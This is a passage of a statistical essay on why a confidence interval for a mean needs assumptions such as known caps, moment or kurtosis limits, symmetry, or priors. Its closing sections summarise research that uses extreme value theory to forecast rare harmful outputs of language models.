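An applied statistician may accept all the mathematics and still object that these distributions are contrived. The $100 million loss was chosen to be rare enough that 10,000 trials would probably miss it. If the engineer planned a million trials, the critic would have to choose a rarer loss. But a real machine's failure rate doesn't depend on how many trials are planned. The machine has one distribution, and the central limit theorem holds for it.

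A theorem also supports the objection. *On Non‐parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t‐test, and Related Problems* (Romano, 2004) shows that the t-test is uniformly valid in large samples over a large class of distributions, and that within this class it is optimal in a worst-case sense. The class has no limit on the size of the values. It only requires that the share of the variance from values more than k standard deviations from the mean shrink to zero as k grows, at a rate that holds for the whole class.

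According to Canay, one way to satisfy this condition is to limit a standardised moment slightly higher than the second. For example, we could require the average cubed absolute deviation from the mean to be at most 20 times the cube of the standard deviation. Normal and exponential distributions of any scale meet this requirement, and so does the plain system, whose ratio is about 9.9. Romano and Shaikh (2012), in *On the uniform asymptotic validity of subsampling and the bootstrap*, proved that bootstrap intervals for the mean are also uniformly valid in large samples under a condition of this kind.

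The Bahadur–Savage theorem does not apply to such a class because the class doesn't contain all mixtures of its members. The mixture with the $100 million loss has a ratio of about 316, so the class excludes it. The rare loss lies 316 standard deviations from the mean and accounts for nearly all of the variance.

Romano's condition is weak enough to be believable for many quantities, such as people's heights or repeated measurements with a good instrument, so the t-interval is a reasonable choice for them in large samples. The condition must be an informed choice, however, because some restrictions that look harmless are not enough. For example, Romano also showed that the t-test is not uniformly valid, even in the limit, over the symmetric distributions on a fixed bounded range.

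The engineer cannot use the 10,000 trials to check whether the condition holds. If the plain system passes a check in 95% of experiments, then by the mixture argument the mixture passes it in at least 0.905 × 95%, or 86%, of experiments. Raising the limit from 20 to 1,000 would include this mixture but still exclude others with rarer losses, which are even harder to detect. The engineer has to rely on knowledge of the machine to justify believing that the true distribution belongs to the class.

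A real machine has a fixed distribution, but we can't learn from the central limit theorem whether 3,000 trials are enough or 3 billion are needed. Measures of harm could plausibly require a large number of trials. Hammouda and colleagues give as examples insurance portfolios with rare catastrophic claims, financial returns with occasional large losses, and satellite positioning systems that sometimes lose their signal.

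The rare part of the population need not be extremely rare. In the construction for a sample of 200 and a 95% interval, it makes up 1.5% of the population. A sample contains three such values on average, but there is about a 5% chance that it contains none, and 5% is all the error a 95% interval allows. Removing these values as outliers would not help, because they belong to the population and the statistician would then be estimating a different mean.

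Hammouda and colleagues proved that no method can, in general, give short intervals for well-behaved distributions and long ones for difficult distributions. If an interval has the required coverage for all distributions with a small effective sample size, it cannot be reliably shorter when the data come from a distribution with a larger effective sample size. An engineer who wants protection against rare, dominant losses therefore has to accept a long interval even if the system has no such losses.

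## Assumptions that restore a finite interval, and their price

An engineer who needs a finite interval has to assume something about the losses. An assumption helps if it limits how far a loss too rare to show up in the trials can move the mean. Many familiar assumptions, such as a finite variance, set no such limit and so make no difference. Even with an assumption that helps, a valid interval has to allow for at least roughly the largest shift in the mean that the assumption permits.

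### How far an unseen loss can move the mean

If a system draws from an ordinary distribution with mean m with probability 1 − ε, and from a rare component with mean h with probability ε, the rare component shifts the overall mean by ε(h − m). In the Bahadur–Savage proof, h increases as ε shrinks so that the shift stays the same however rare the component is. Each of the following limits prevents this.

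- **A cap.** If no loss can exceed B, then h is at most B and the shift is at most Bε.
- **A limit on the standard deviation.** The component adds about ε(h − m)² to the variance. If the standard deviation is at most σ, then h − m is at most about σ/√ε, and the shift is at most about σ√ε.
- **A limit on another moment.** For some power p above 1, let v be a known limit on the p-th root of the average of |deviation from the mean|^p. The component adds about ε|h − m|^p to that average, so the shift is at most about vε^(1 − 1/p). With p = 2 this is the limit for the standard deviation.

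When the standard deviation is bounded, a rarer loss can add less to the mean. If the bound is $10,000, a loss that occurs in three of 10,000 uses can be as large as $577,000, which adds $173 to the mean. A loss that occurs once in a million uses can be as large as $10 million, but it adds only $10.

The most troublesome component is therefore the most common one that the trials could plausibly miss. All n trials miss a component of probability 3/n with probability (1 − 3/n)^n, or about 5%, which is the most error a 95% interval allows. Setting ε to 3/n gives the approximate width of the interval under each assumption.

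| Known limit | Largest shift at ε = 3/n | Example with 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| No loss above B | 3B/n | $30,000 if B is $100 million |
| Standard deviation at most σ | 1.7σ/√n | $173 if σ is $10,000 |
| p-th moment limit v, p = 1.5 | v(3/n)^(1/3) | $669 if v is $10,000 |
| p-th moment limit v, p = 4 | v(3/n)^(3/4) | $23 if v is $10,000 |

These amounts come on top of the ordinary sampling error.

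### The price of a cap

For a cap, the price is easy to derive exactly. Suppose all n trials are free of losses and the engineer reports an upper bound u. A system that loses B with probability q has a mean of qB and produces a clean record with probability (1 − q)^n. If u were below qB for some q that makes this probability more than 5%, the bound would fail too often. So u must be at least

B × (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) ≈ 3B/n.

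The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, and for 99% confidence it becomes 4.6. A record of 10,000 clean trials gives an upper bound of 30 cents if the cap is $1,000, and $30,000 if the cap is $100 million. No analysis can lower these bounds at the same confidence level, because a clean record contains no further information. Gaffke's interval, which treats one extra observation as a loss at the cap, achieves them. Ming and colleagues give its endpoints for any constant record. If every trial costs the same amount c, the upper bound is about c + 3(B − c)/n.

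The rule also gives the number of clean trials needed to show that the expected loss is at most a given amount. For $10, the engineer needs about 300 clean trials if the cap is $1,000, and 30 million if it is $100 million.

The actual record has 100 losses of $200, so the bound must also allow for ordinary sampling error, and it then depends heavily on the method used.

| Cap | 3B/n | 95% upper bound, Hoeffding | 95% upper bound, Gaffke |
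|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0.06 | $4.45 | $2.36 |
| $1,000 | $0.30 | $14.24 | $2.48 |
| $10,000 | $3 | about $124 | about $5 |
| $1 million | $300 | about $12,200 | about $300 |
| $100 million | $30,000 | about $1.2 million | about $30,000 |

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the sample average and the cap, so its interval must be wide enough for the largest possible spread, that of a system that costs $100 million in half of all uses and nothing in the others. The individual losses in the record plainly rule out such a system. Gaffke's interval uses all of those losses, so it has to allow only for what the record could have missed.

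Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, arrived at the same bound before learning of Gaffke's work. In their version, the $30,000 comes from assigning all the probability beyond the largest observed loss to the cap, which makes the mean as large as possible. With 10,000 trials, the 95th percentile of that probability is about 0.0003, which is 3/n again. Multiplying it by the $100 million cap gives $30,000.

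Learned-Miller and Thomas conjectured that their bound was valid and sketched a proof that it is never looser than an older bound by Anderson, which is tighter than Hoeffding's. A theorem by Vlassis and Thomas has since settled whether the bound is valid.

### When the price of a cap is negligible

Romano and Wolf proved that when all values lie in a known range, the half-length of a valid interval cannot, in the limit of large samples, reliably be less than 1.96σ/√n, where σ is the true standard deviation. This is the half-length of the textbook interval. Their proof makes large values slightly more probable and small ones slightly less so, which moves the mean by an amount of the order of σ/√n. A sample of n observations is not enough to detect this change reliably.

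Anderson's interval is longer than this minimum. It contains the mean of every distribution that fits inside a band around the observed distribution function. For uniformly distributed values, it is 2.4 times the minimum length, so it needs nearly six times as many observations as an ideal method to be equally short. Romano and Wolf constructed an interval that is valid at every sample size and approaches the minimum length as the sample grows. They concluded that requiring validity causes a negligible loss of efficiency.

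That conclusion holds in the limit of many trials, and a high cap can require more trials than anyone could run. The width that the cap adds to the interval shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the width from ordinary sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the sampling error eventually dominates. For the plain system with a cap of $1,000, this happens at about 8,400 trials, so the engineer's 10,000 are just enough. With a cap of $100 million, it takes about 84 trillion. For measures of harm, where the conceivable worst case may be a million times the typical loss, the width added by the cap is not negligible in any feasible experiment.

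The engineer also has to know the cap before seeing the data. If the engineer instead set the cap at ten times the largest observed loss, or $2,000, Gaffke's upper bound would be about $2.70. But the mixture with the $100 million loss has a mean of $1,002 and produces the same kind of record in 90.5% of experiments.

### A known limit on the standard deviation

A limit on the spread can give a much narrower interval than a cap, and it allows losses of any size as long as the largest are rare enough. Suppose the engineer knows that the standard deviation of a single loss is at most $10,000. The average of 10,000 independent trials then has a standard deviation of at most $100. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that this average is more than 4.47 standard deviations from the true mean is at most 5%. So, with 95% confidence, the true mean is at most about $450 above the observed average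 of $2.

This calculation doesn't use the observed standard deviation of $19.90. The engineer has to allow for a standard deviation of $10,000, even if the true one is 500 times smaller, because a rare loss that didn't appear in the trials could account for the difference.

Chebyshev's inequality gives wide intervals at high confidence. At 99.9%, the margin rises from $447 to about $3,160, although the shift from an unseen component rises only from $173 to $263. Much of the increase comes from using the sample average, which a single extreme value can throw far off. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (Wang and Ramdas, 2023) describes intervals that replace the average with an estimate that dampens extreme values. Their length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the permitted error rate. This makes them narrower than Chebyshev's at high confidence,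 but they still require the same known limit on the variance.

If losses are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite, a known limit on their p-th moment, for some p between 1 and 2, still gives a finite interval. Wang and Ramdas report interval lengths that shrink like n^(−(p − 1)/p), the same rate as the shift in the mean that an unseen component can cause. For p = 1.5 this rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the interval takes eight times as many trials, compared with four times under a limit on the standard deviation. As p approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero, so additional trials narrow the interval less and less.

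### What a moment above the second adds

When the only assumption is an upper limit σ on the standard deviation, running more trials doesn't make up for a loose limit. The unseen component can shift the mean by 1.7σ/√n, which shrinks at the same rate as the ordinary sampling error. If σ is 500 times the true standard deviation, the interval is therefore hundreds of times longer than the textbook one at every sample size.

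If we assume a limit on the pth moment for some p above 2, the shift v(3/n)^(1 − 1/p) shrinks faster than 1/√n, so the unseen component eventually matters less than ordinary sampling error. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada used this to construct an interval that is valid at every sample size. As n grows, its length approaches that of the textbook interval, which depends on the true standard deviation rather than the assumed limit.

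The method starts with a statistic for each candidate mean m,

exp(λ × Σ(x − m) − (λ²/2) × Σ(x − m)² − κnλ^q),

where the sums run over all observed losses x, λ is a small number that the analyst chooses, q is the smaller of p and 3, and the constant κ depends on the known moment limit. At the true mean, the expected value of this statistic is at most 1. By Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 with probability at most 5%, so the analyst can reject any m for which it does. Solving for m gives a margin of roughly

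ln(20)/(nλ) + λ × (observed variance)/2 + κλ^(q − 1).

If λ is proportional to 1/√n, the first two terms shrink like 1/√n and the third shrinks faster, because q is above 2. The known moment limit appears only in the third term, so the data can determine the length of the interval while the assumption guarantees its coverage.

The squared deviations grow as m moves away from the data, so very distant candidates would pass the test again. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada exclude them with a Chebyshev range based on the known moment limit, which uses up a small part of the permitted error. The margin above is also slightly longer than the textbook one, so they combine it with another construction whose length matches the textbook one as the number of trials grows. The guarantee holds even if the trials are dependent, as long as the expected loss and the moment limit stay the same whatever happened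 in earlier trials.

A tighter limit helps after fewer trials. For the plain system, the fourth root of the average fourth power of the deviation is about $63. If the engineer knows that this value is at most $100, an unseen component matters less than ordinary sampling error after about 2,400 trials. If the known limit is $10,000, this takes more than 200 billion trials.

### A limit on kurtosis

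All the limits so far are amounts of money, but kurtosis has no unit. It is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation, so it stays the same if every loss becomes a thousand times larger. It is 3 for a normal distribution, about 98 for the plain system and about 100,000 for the mixture with the $100 million loss.

Derumigny and colleagues showed that a known limit K on the kurtosis is enough for a valid interval that approaches the textbook one as the sample grows. The limit works because a component with probability ε can then account for at most a fraction √(Kε) of the variance. With K = 200 and ε = 3/10,000, that fraction is 24%. An unseen loss therefore cannot put the engineer's observed standard deviation far below the true one, and it can add at most about 20 cents to the mean.

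Their interval is the textbook interval with a margin added. The margin comes from known bounds on the difference between the distribution of a standardised average and the normal curve, and it vanishes as the sample grows. They also proved that if an interval has uniform coverage of 95% over a class in the limit, as the t-interval does for some classes, then for any slightly lower level there is a sample size from which its coverage is at least that level for the whole class. Reporting the whole number line for smaller samples makes the interval valid at that lower level for every sample size.

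The kurtosis result shows that inference about a mean is possible with a known limit on kurtosis, which places no limit on any moment in dollars. Wang and Ramdas's claim that some moment limit above the first must be known is therefore too strong.

However, a bound on kurtosis is a strong assumption in another way. For a system with only two outcomes, a kurtosis of at most 200 means that the rarer outcome has a probability of at least about 1 in 200. An engineer who assumes this has assumed that there are no rarer failures, when the trials were usually meant to find out whether there are. The assumption suits measurement errors much better than accidents.

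### The effective sample size

Hammouda and colleagues worked out what an interval must cost if the engineer assumes less than a fixed kurtosis limit. The price depends on the effective sample size, which is the number of trials n multiplied by the share of the variance that they can be expected to reveal. For a permitted error δ, this visible share is the largest fraction a for which values within

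√(na / ln(1/δ))

standard deviations of the mean account for at least a fraction a of the variance. With 10,000 trials and δ = 5%, values up to about 58 standard deviations from the mean count as visible when a is 1. This includes the $200 losses of the plain system but not the $100 million loss in the mixture.

Suppose the engineer knows only that the visible share is at least a. The best possible length is then, up to a constant factor,

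σ × √(ln(1/δ) / (na)),

provided that n × a is large enough compared with ln(1/δ). This is the length one could achieve with a known standard deviation and n × a trials instead of n. An engineer who assumes a visible share of at least 1% gets an interval about ten times as long as one who assumes 100%. If the assumed share is as low as 3/n, the length is about σ itself and no longer shrinks as the sample grows.

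The interval does not require a known standard deviation. Hammouda and colleagues divide the trials into blocks and estimate the mean by the median of the block averages. They estimate the variance by the median of the block variances. With high probability, the variance estimate is between a/4 times and 10 times the true variance. When it is, the true standard deviation can be up to 2/√a times the estimated one, so the interval has to be long enough to allow for that.

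The engineer cannot shorten the interval by estimating the visible share from the data. The proof compares two systems that differ only in a rare component. The following version uses 200 trials, and results can be gains (positive) or losses (negative).

1. In both systems, 99.25% of results follow a bell curve with a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of $10.
2. In the difficult system, the other 0.75% are losses of about $1,323, which bring the mean down to $0. In the easy system, they are zeros, and the mean is about $9.93.
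3. With probability 0.9925^200, or about 22%, none of the 200 results comes from the rare component. Such samples have the same distribution for both systems.
4. A 95% interval that is valid for the difficult system may exclude $0 in at most 5% of experiments. In at least 17% of experiments, it must therefore contain $0 although the rare component did not appear.
5. Those samples are just as frequent for the easy system, so there too the interval contains $0 in at least 17% of experiments. It must also contain $9.93 in at least 95%. In at least 12% of experiments it contains both, which makes it at least $9.93 long.

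The textbook interval for the easy system would be about $2.80 wide. The easy system has an effective sample size of nearly 200, but its interval has to allow for the difficult system, whose effective sample size is about 3. The engineer must therefore choose a minimum visible share before seeing the data.

In their simulations, Hammouda and colleagues compared their interval with Student's t-interval and with a 2016 method by Devroye, Lerasle, Lugosi and Oliveira. The 2016 method requires averages of moderately large blocks to fall on each side of the true mean with probability at least one third. The mixture with the $100 million loss badly violates this condition, because even the average of all 10,000 trials falls below the mean 90.5% of the time.

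The test distributions were mixtures with visible shares of 1, 0.25 and 0.1, and the new method assumed a share of at least 0.25 throughout. At a share of 1, the new interval was about as long as the 2016 one, and both had the required coverage. The 2016 method's coverage began to drop at 0.25 and was well below the required level at 0.1. The t-interval also covered the mean too rarely. The new intervals were longer and had the required coverage in every case.

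The theory does not guarantee the success at 0.1, because the true share was below the assumed one, and that success may not carry over to other distributions with the same share. The theorem also does not specify its constants, which the researchers set by simulation on the well-behaved case. The results therefore support the method in practice but do not prove that this version is valid.

### Symmetry and a single peak

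Some assumptions restrict the shape of a distribution without setting a numerical limit, and symmetry alone is enough to restore a finite interval. If a distribution is symmetric around its mean, a rare loss $100 million above the mean requires an equally rare result $100 million below it, and the two cancel. An unseen component can then be any size without moving the mean.

The mean of a symmetric distribution is also its median, and data can bound the median without any limit on the values. The range from the smallest to the largest of ten observations contains the median with probability at least 99.8%. This kind of interval is valid for every symmetric distribution, unlike the t-interval. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Scheffé and Tukey in 1945 and extends it to samples with missing values.

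Assuming that the distribution has a single peak does not make the interval finite, because the tail can still extend any distance. Every single-peaked distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions that start or end at the peak, by a theorem that Khintchine published in 1938 and *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022) uses. The theorem does not limit how far those uniform distributions extend. Suppose losses have a mean of $2 and become steadily less common as they get larger. Now let 1 in 100,000 losses come instead from a uniform distribution between $0 and $200 million. The density still falls steadily from its peak at zero, but the mean is now about $1,002, and 10,000 trials have a 90.5% chance of including no losses from the added distribution.

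The assumption of a symmetric distribution with a single peak is so restrictive that one observation is enough for a finite confidence interval. *Confidence Intervals from One One Observation* gives Robbins's argument for this case. The statistician fixes a number a before seeing the observation x, and reports x plus or minus t times the distance between x and a. The interval misses the centre only if x lands much closer to a than to the centre. Because the density falls off on both sides of the centre, the probability of this is at most 1/(t + 1). With t = 19, the interval has at least 95% coverage. If a is $0 and x is $5, the interval runs from −$90 to $100.

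Symmetry is of little use for measures of harm. The plain system causes no loss in 99% of uses and never earns money, so the distribution of its losses is not symmetric. Symmetry is more believable for the difference between two measurements of the same object with the same instrument. Even there, a sample can refute the assumption but not confirm it, because a rare one-sided error would break the symmetry but seldom appear in the sample.

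### Which assumptions are enough

Most of the assumptions that fail require each distribution to have some limit but do not specify its value.

| Assumption | Finite valid interval? | What an unseen component of probability ε can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finite variance of unknown size | No | Move the mean any distance, since the mixture's variance is larger but still finite |
| A cap that exists but is unknown | No | Move the mean any distance, since the mixture also has a largest loss |
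| All moments finite | No | Move the mean any distance, since adding one possible value keeps every moment finite |
| A single peak | No | Move the mean any distance by spreading thinly over a huge range |
| Known cap B | Yes | Move the mean by at most Bε |
| Known limit σ on the standard deviation | Yes | Move the mean by at most about σ√ε |
| Known limit v on a p-th moment, p above 1 | Yes | Move the mean by at most about vε^(1 − 1/p) |
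| Known limit K on kurtosis | Yes | Supply at most a fraction √(Kε) of the variance |
| Known minimum a for the visible share | Yes, if na is large enough | Hide at most a fraction of about 1 − a of the variance |
| Symmetry | Yes | Not move the mean, because the two sides cancel |

### Why the sample cannot supply the limit

A limit on the standard deviation is enough to get a finite interval from Chebyshev's inequality. To obtain that limit from the trials, the engineer would have to estimate the variance, which is itself a mean. If x and y are the losses in two independent trials, the variance is the average value of (x − y)²/2. The engineer can therefore divide the 10,000 trials into 5,000 pairs and estimate the mean of this non-negative quantity.

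Such a quantity has a lower bound but no upper one. Most likely, the 100 losses of $200 fall in 100 different pairs out of the 5,000. In that case, Gaffke's method gives a 95% lower confidence bound of about $18 for the standard deviation. The trials can therefore refute an assumed limit of $10 on the standard deviation, but they cannot support a limit of $10,000.

Hammouda and colleagues' method has the same asymmetry. It gives a lower bound on the variance for every distribution with a finite variance, but an upper bound requires assuming a minimum for the visible share. They also proved that no other estimate could do substantially better. If the visible share may be as low as 1%, the data cannot determine the variance to within much less than a factor of 100.

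The engineer could instead bound the variance by assuming a limit on the variance of the squared differences, in effect a limit on the fourth moment of the losses. Checking that limit against the trials means bounding the mean of a fourth power, which requires a limit on the eighth moment, and so on, so at some point the engineer has to assume a number that the trials did not provide. Using a ratio such as kurtosis doesn't avoid this, because a rare loss can raise the kurtosis from 98 to 100,000 and still be absent from nine records in ten.

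## Priors and fitted tails as substitutes for a known limit

An engineer who cannot state a limit on the losses can still get a finite answer in two ways. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible distribution of losses, and updates it with the trials. Extreme value theory fits a curve to the largest observed losses and extends it to larger, unseen losses. Both methods replace the limit with an assumption about unseen losses, and the answer can depend far more on that assumption than on the data.

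### Two priors and one record

Suppose two engineers agree that the system is either the plain one, with a mean of $2, or the mixture with the $100 million loss, with a mean of about $1,002. They disagree about how likely the mixture is. Both then see the record of 10,000 trials, which is 0.905 times as probable under the mixture as under the plain system. By Bayes' theorem, each multiplies their odds of the mixture by 0.905.

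| | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the mixture before the trials | 0.1% | 50% |
| Chance the engineer gave to seeing no $100 million loss | 99.99% | 95.2% |
| Probability of the mixture after the trials | 0.09% | 47.5% |
| Expected loss per use after the trials | $2.90 | $477 |

The first prior fits the record better by a factor of only 1.05, but the expected losses differ by a factor of more than 160.

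A third engineer agrees with the second about everything except the size of the rare loss, which the third puts at $100 billion. This engineer's expected loss after the trials is about $475,000. The record fits the second and third priors equally well, because it contains no information about the size of a loss that didn't occur.

All three answers are finite because each engineer's expected loss was finite before the trials. For losses that can't be negative, the expected loss after the trials is at most the expected loss before them, divided by the probability the prior gave the record. A prior can also make the expected loss infinite. Suppose the rare loss is $1 million with probability one half, $2 million with probability one quarter, $4 million with probability one eighth, and so on. Each possibility adds $500,000 to the expected size, so the total is infinite, and it stays infinite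 after 10,000 trials without the loss.

None of this contradicts the Bahadur–Savage theorem, because a Bayesian 95% interval contains the true mean with 95% probability on average over the prior, not for every distribution. After the trials, the first engineer is more than 99.9% sure that the mean is $2. If the system is the mixture, an engineer with this prior will reach the same wrong conclusion in 90.5% of experiments.

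### How small changes to a prior can reverse the answer

The engineers' priors were far apart, whereas Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, studied priors that are nearly the same. They begin with a case where Bayesian inference is stable. A bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. Someone draws a coin and flips ten heads in a row, so the probability that it is the unfair coin is about 91%. A statistician who thinks the bag holds 100 coins, or that the fair coins are very slightly biased, gets nearly the same answer.

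This stability can disappear when the observations are finely measured numbers. Suppose a statistician wants the mean of an unknown distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1, and specifies a prior for its first k moments but leaves everything else about the distribution open. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) proves that some priors matching this description give a posterior mean close to 0 and others give one close to 1. This holds for any k and any number of observations, if the measurements are fine enough.

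A simple example has a single observation, 0.5, and a family of candidate distributions indexed by θ, which lies between 0 and 1. Candidates with θ near 0 have most of their probability near 0, and those with θ near 1 have most of it near 1. If every θ is equally likely beforehand, the expected mean after the observation is one half. Reducing the density in a tiny interval around 0.5 to a billionth of its former value, except in candidates with θ of at least 0.999, barely changes any candidate in total variation distance. But it makes an observation of 0.5 almost impossible under every candidate with θ below 0.999, so the expected mean after the observation rises to nearly 1.

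Brittleness is a separate problem from the one Bahadur and Savage found. It occurs here even though the values have a known cap of 1, so Hoeffding's inequality would give a valid interval that narrows as observations accumulate. It arises because Bayes' theorem uses the probability of the exact data under each candidate, and a tiny change to a candidate can change that probability by a huge factor.

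One objection is that nobody would hold a prior with a gap exactly where the observation later fell. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, and that milder versions are also unstable. In one of these, the probability of the data under each candidate must lie within a factor α of a reference value. If the prior expectation of the mean is 0.375, such a prior can give a value above 0.75 a probability of at most 50% before the data are seen. After the data are seen, this maximum stays at 50% with α = 1, but the data are then equally probable under every candidate, so nothing can be learned. The maximum rises to 80% with α = 2 and to 99% with α = 10.

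Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, proposed handling small errors in a model by conditioning on the data being close to what was observed, instead of exactly equal to it. In practice this often means raising the probability of the data to a power below 1. But the method does not help with a missing loss. With a power of one half, the engineer's factor of 0.905 becomes 0.951, so the record counts for even less and the prior for more.

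A better reply is that a prior can be based on evidence. The brittleness theorems give the extremes over all priors that meet the stated constraints, treating each as equally acceptable. An engineer who has inspected the machine and found a fuse that limits the damage has good reason to reject most of those priors. But the evidence has to support the prior's assumptions about both the frequency and the size of the rare loss, because 10,000 trials will hardly correct a mistake about either.

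### Using only the part of a prior that one can defend

Assessors of safety-critical software, such as a nuclear power plant's protection system, often have almost no failures to learn from, which makes any specific formula for the prior questionable, as *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) points out. But an assessor may be able to defend a single statement, such as 90% confidence that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. Conservative Bayesian inference, which assessors developed for this situation, considers every prior that agrees with the statement and reports the worst result.

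For example, suppose that design evidence makes an assessor 90% confident that a machine has no catastrophic fault, and 10,000 uses have gone by without a catastrophe. The assessor wants the probability that the next 10,000 will too. If a faulty machine gets through 10,000 uses with probability u, the answer is

(0.9 + 0.1u²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1u).

This is smallest, at 97.4%, when u is about 0.487, which means a fault that strikes once in about 13,900 uses. A fault this rare could easily go unseen in the first 10,000 uses and still cause a failure in the next 10,000. If the assessor's initial confidence is only 50%, the worst case falls to 82.8%. With no initial confidence, it can be arbitrarily close to zero, however long the clean record is.

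Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much an ordinary prior can add without evidence. They started with the common uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under this prior, 4,602 uses without failure are enough to conclude with 99% probability that the next 46 will all succeed. They then kept only the total probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three broad ranges, and took the worst case over all priors with those totals. The same conclusion required about 39,000 to 47,000 uses without failure, depending on where the ranges began and ended. The difference comes entirely from the shape of the uniform prior within the ranges.

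If the assessor has specified probabilities for only two ranges, one failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, no matter how many successes surround it. The worst prior puts all of the lower range's probability on a perfect system, which the failure rules out, and the rest on a system that almost always fails. Salako and Muhammad accept this result as a sign that the assessor's stated beliefs are too weak to support the claim. They also acknowledge that the partial priors strongly influence the conclusions.

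The method concerns the probability of failure, so the engineer still needs a limit on the size of the loss. In the example with 90% confidence, a fault that costs $100 million can add at most about $393 to the expected loss per use. If the fault could cost $100 billion, it could add $393,000. The worst fault for this question occurs once in about 9,600 uses, so the worst prior depends on what the assessor wants to know.

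### Extending the tail beyond the largest loss

Extreme value theory uses the rate at which losses become rarer as they get larger. The engineer chooses a high threshold and looks only at the excess, the amount by which a loss exceeds it. For a broad class of distributions, the excess over a sufficiently high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution, in which the probability of an excess above w is

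(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ is an amount in dollars. The shape parameter ξ measures how heavy the tail is. If ξ is 0.5, very large excesses become about 100 times rarer with each tenfold increase in size. If ξ is 1, they become only about ten times rarer. Each tenfold range of losses then adds about as much to the mean as the range before it, and since there is no largest loss, the mean is infinite. If ξ is greater than 1, each range adds more than the one before.

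When ξ is between 0 and 1, the average excess is σ/(1 − ξ). If σ is $1,000, the average excess is $2,000 for ξ = 0.5, $10,000 for ξ = 0.9 and $100,000 for ξ = 0.99. When ξ is near 1, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the estimated mean.

This method assumes that unseen losses continue the pattern of the largest observed ones. The theorem behind it doesn't guarantee this for any particular threshold, because the required threshold depends on the unknown distribution. The engineer's record has no pattern to extend, since all 100 losses are exactly $200. Even if the losses varied, the fitted curve would usually be the same for the mixture as for the plain system.

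### War deaths and the world's population

In some cases a cap is known but too high to make the sample average reliable. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. For the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, they estimated a ξ of 1.5, with a standard error of 0.12. A ξ of 1.5 would make the average number of deaths infinite, but no war can kill more than the world's population, which was 7.2 billion in 2015.

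To use this cap, they scaled each death toll to the present world population. They then stretched the scale so that 7.2 billion moved to infinity and much smaller numbers hardly changed, fitted the Pareto curve, and converted the result back. The resulting "shadow mean" for conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths on the adjusted scale was 36.9 million deaths, while the sample average was 17.7 million. With other thresholds, the shadow mean was between 1.85 and 2.88 times the sample average.

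With such a heavy tail, the observed mean is usually too low, but it is still unbiased. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) therefore overstates the problem when it says that the observed mean is not an estimator of the true mean.

Raising the cap to 9 billion increases the shadow mean by only about 9%. The shape of the curve below the cap matters more, but no conflict in the data killed more than 19% of the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb checked their estimate by repeatedly removing up to a tenth of the largest conflicts, and ξ stayed above 1 more than 99% of the time. This is good evidence that gaps in the historical record don't explain the heavy tail, but it can't show that the curve continues in the same way up to the cap. Without the curve, the 3B/n rule implies that a valid upper bound on the mean from 331 independent conflicts would have to allow about 65 million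 deaths per conflict for unseen wars alone.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers test a language model on thousands of queries and then release it to answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory to forecast failures that appear only at the larger scale. For each query, they measure the probability of a harmful answer rather than only recording whether one occurred. This probability can be informative even if it is one in a billion.

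On a suitable scale, the highest of these probabilities often follow a straight line as queries get rarer. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest and extend it. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10^−12 of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^−6. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the line predicts 10^−3 for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10^−1.5, or about 3%, for the riskiest in 100,000.

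The researchers tested this with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a lognormal curve fitted to all the queries. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

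Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a similar approach, first estimating the risk of individual queries and then using extreme value theory to find the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds a given level.

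These methods forecast the probability of a type of answer, mostly for the riskiest queries, rather than the mean harm. A 3% chance of dangerous instructions could mean trivial or enormous expected harm, depending on what people do with them. The scores are also probabilities, so they cannot exceed 1, but the harm has no such limit.

### When the test lacks a rare kind of query

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same forecasting method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecasts of the highest probability were too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

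They divided the forecast error into parts. Chance variation among the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high when the line is fitted to ten of them. If the true tail is curved instead of straight, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the test set lacks a rare, risky kind of query that occurs in later use, the forecast tends to be too low.

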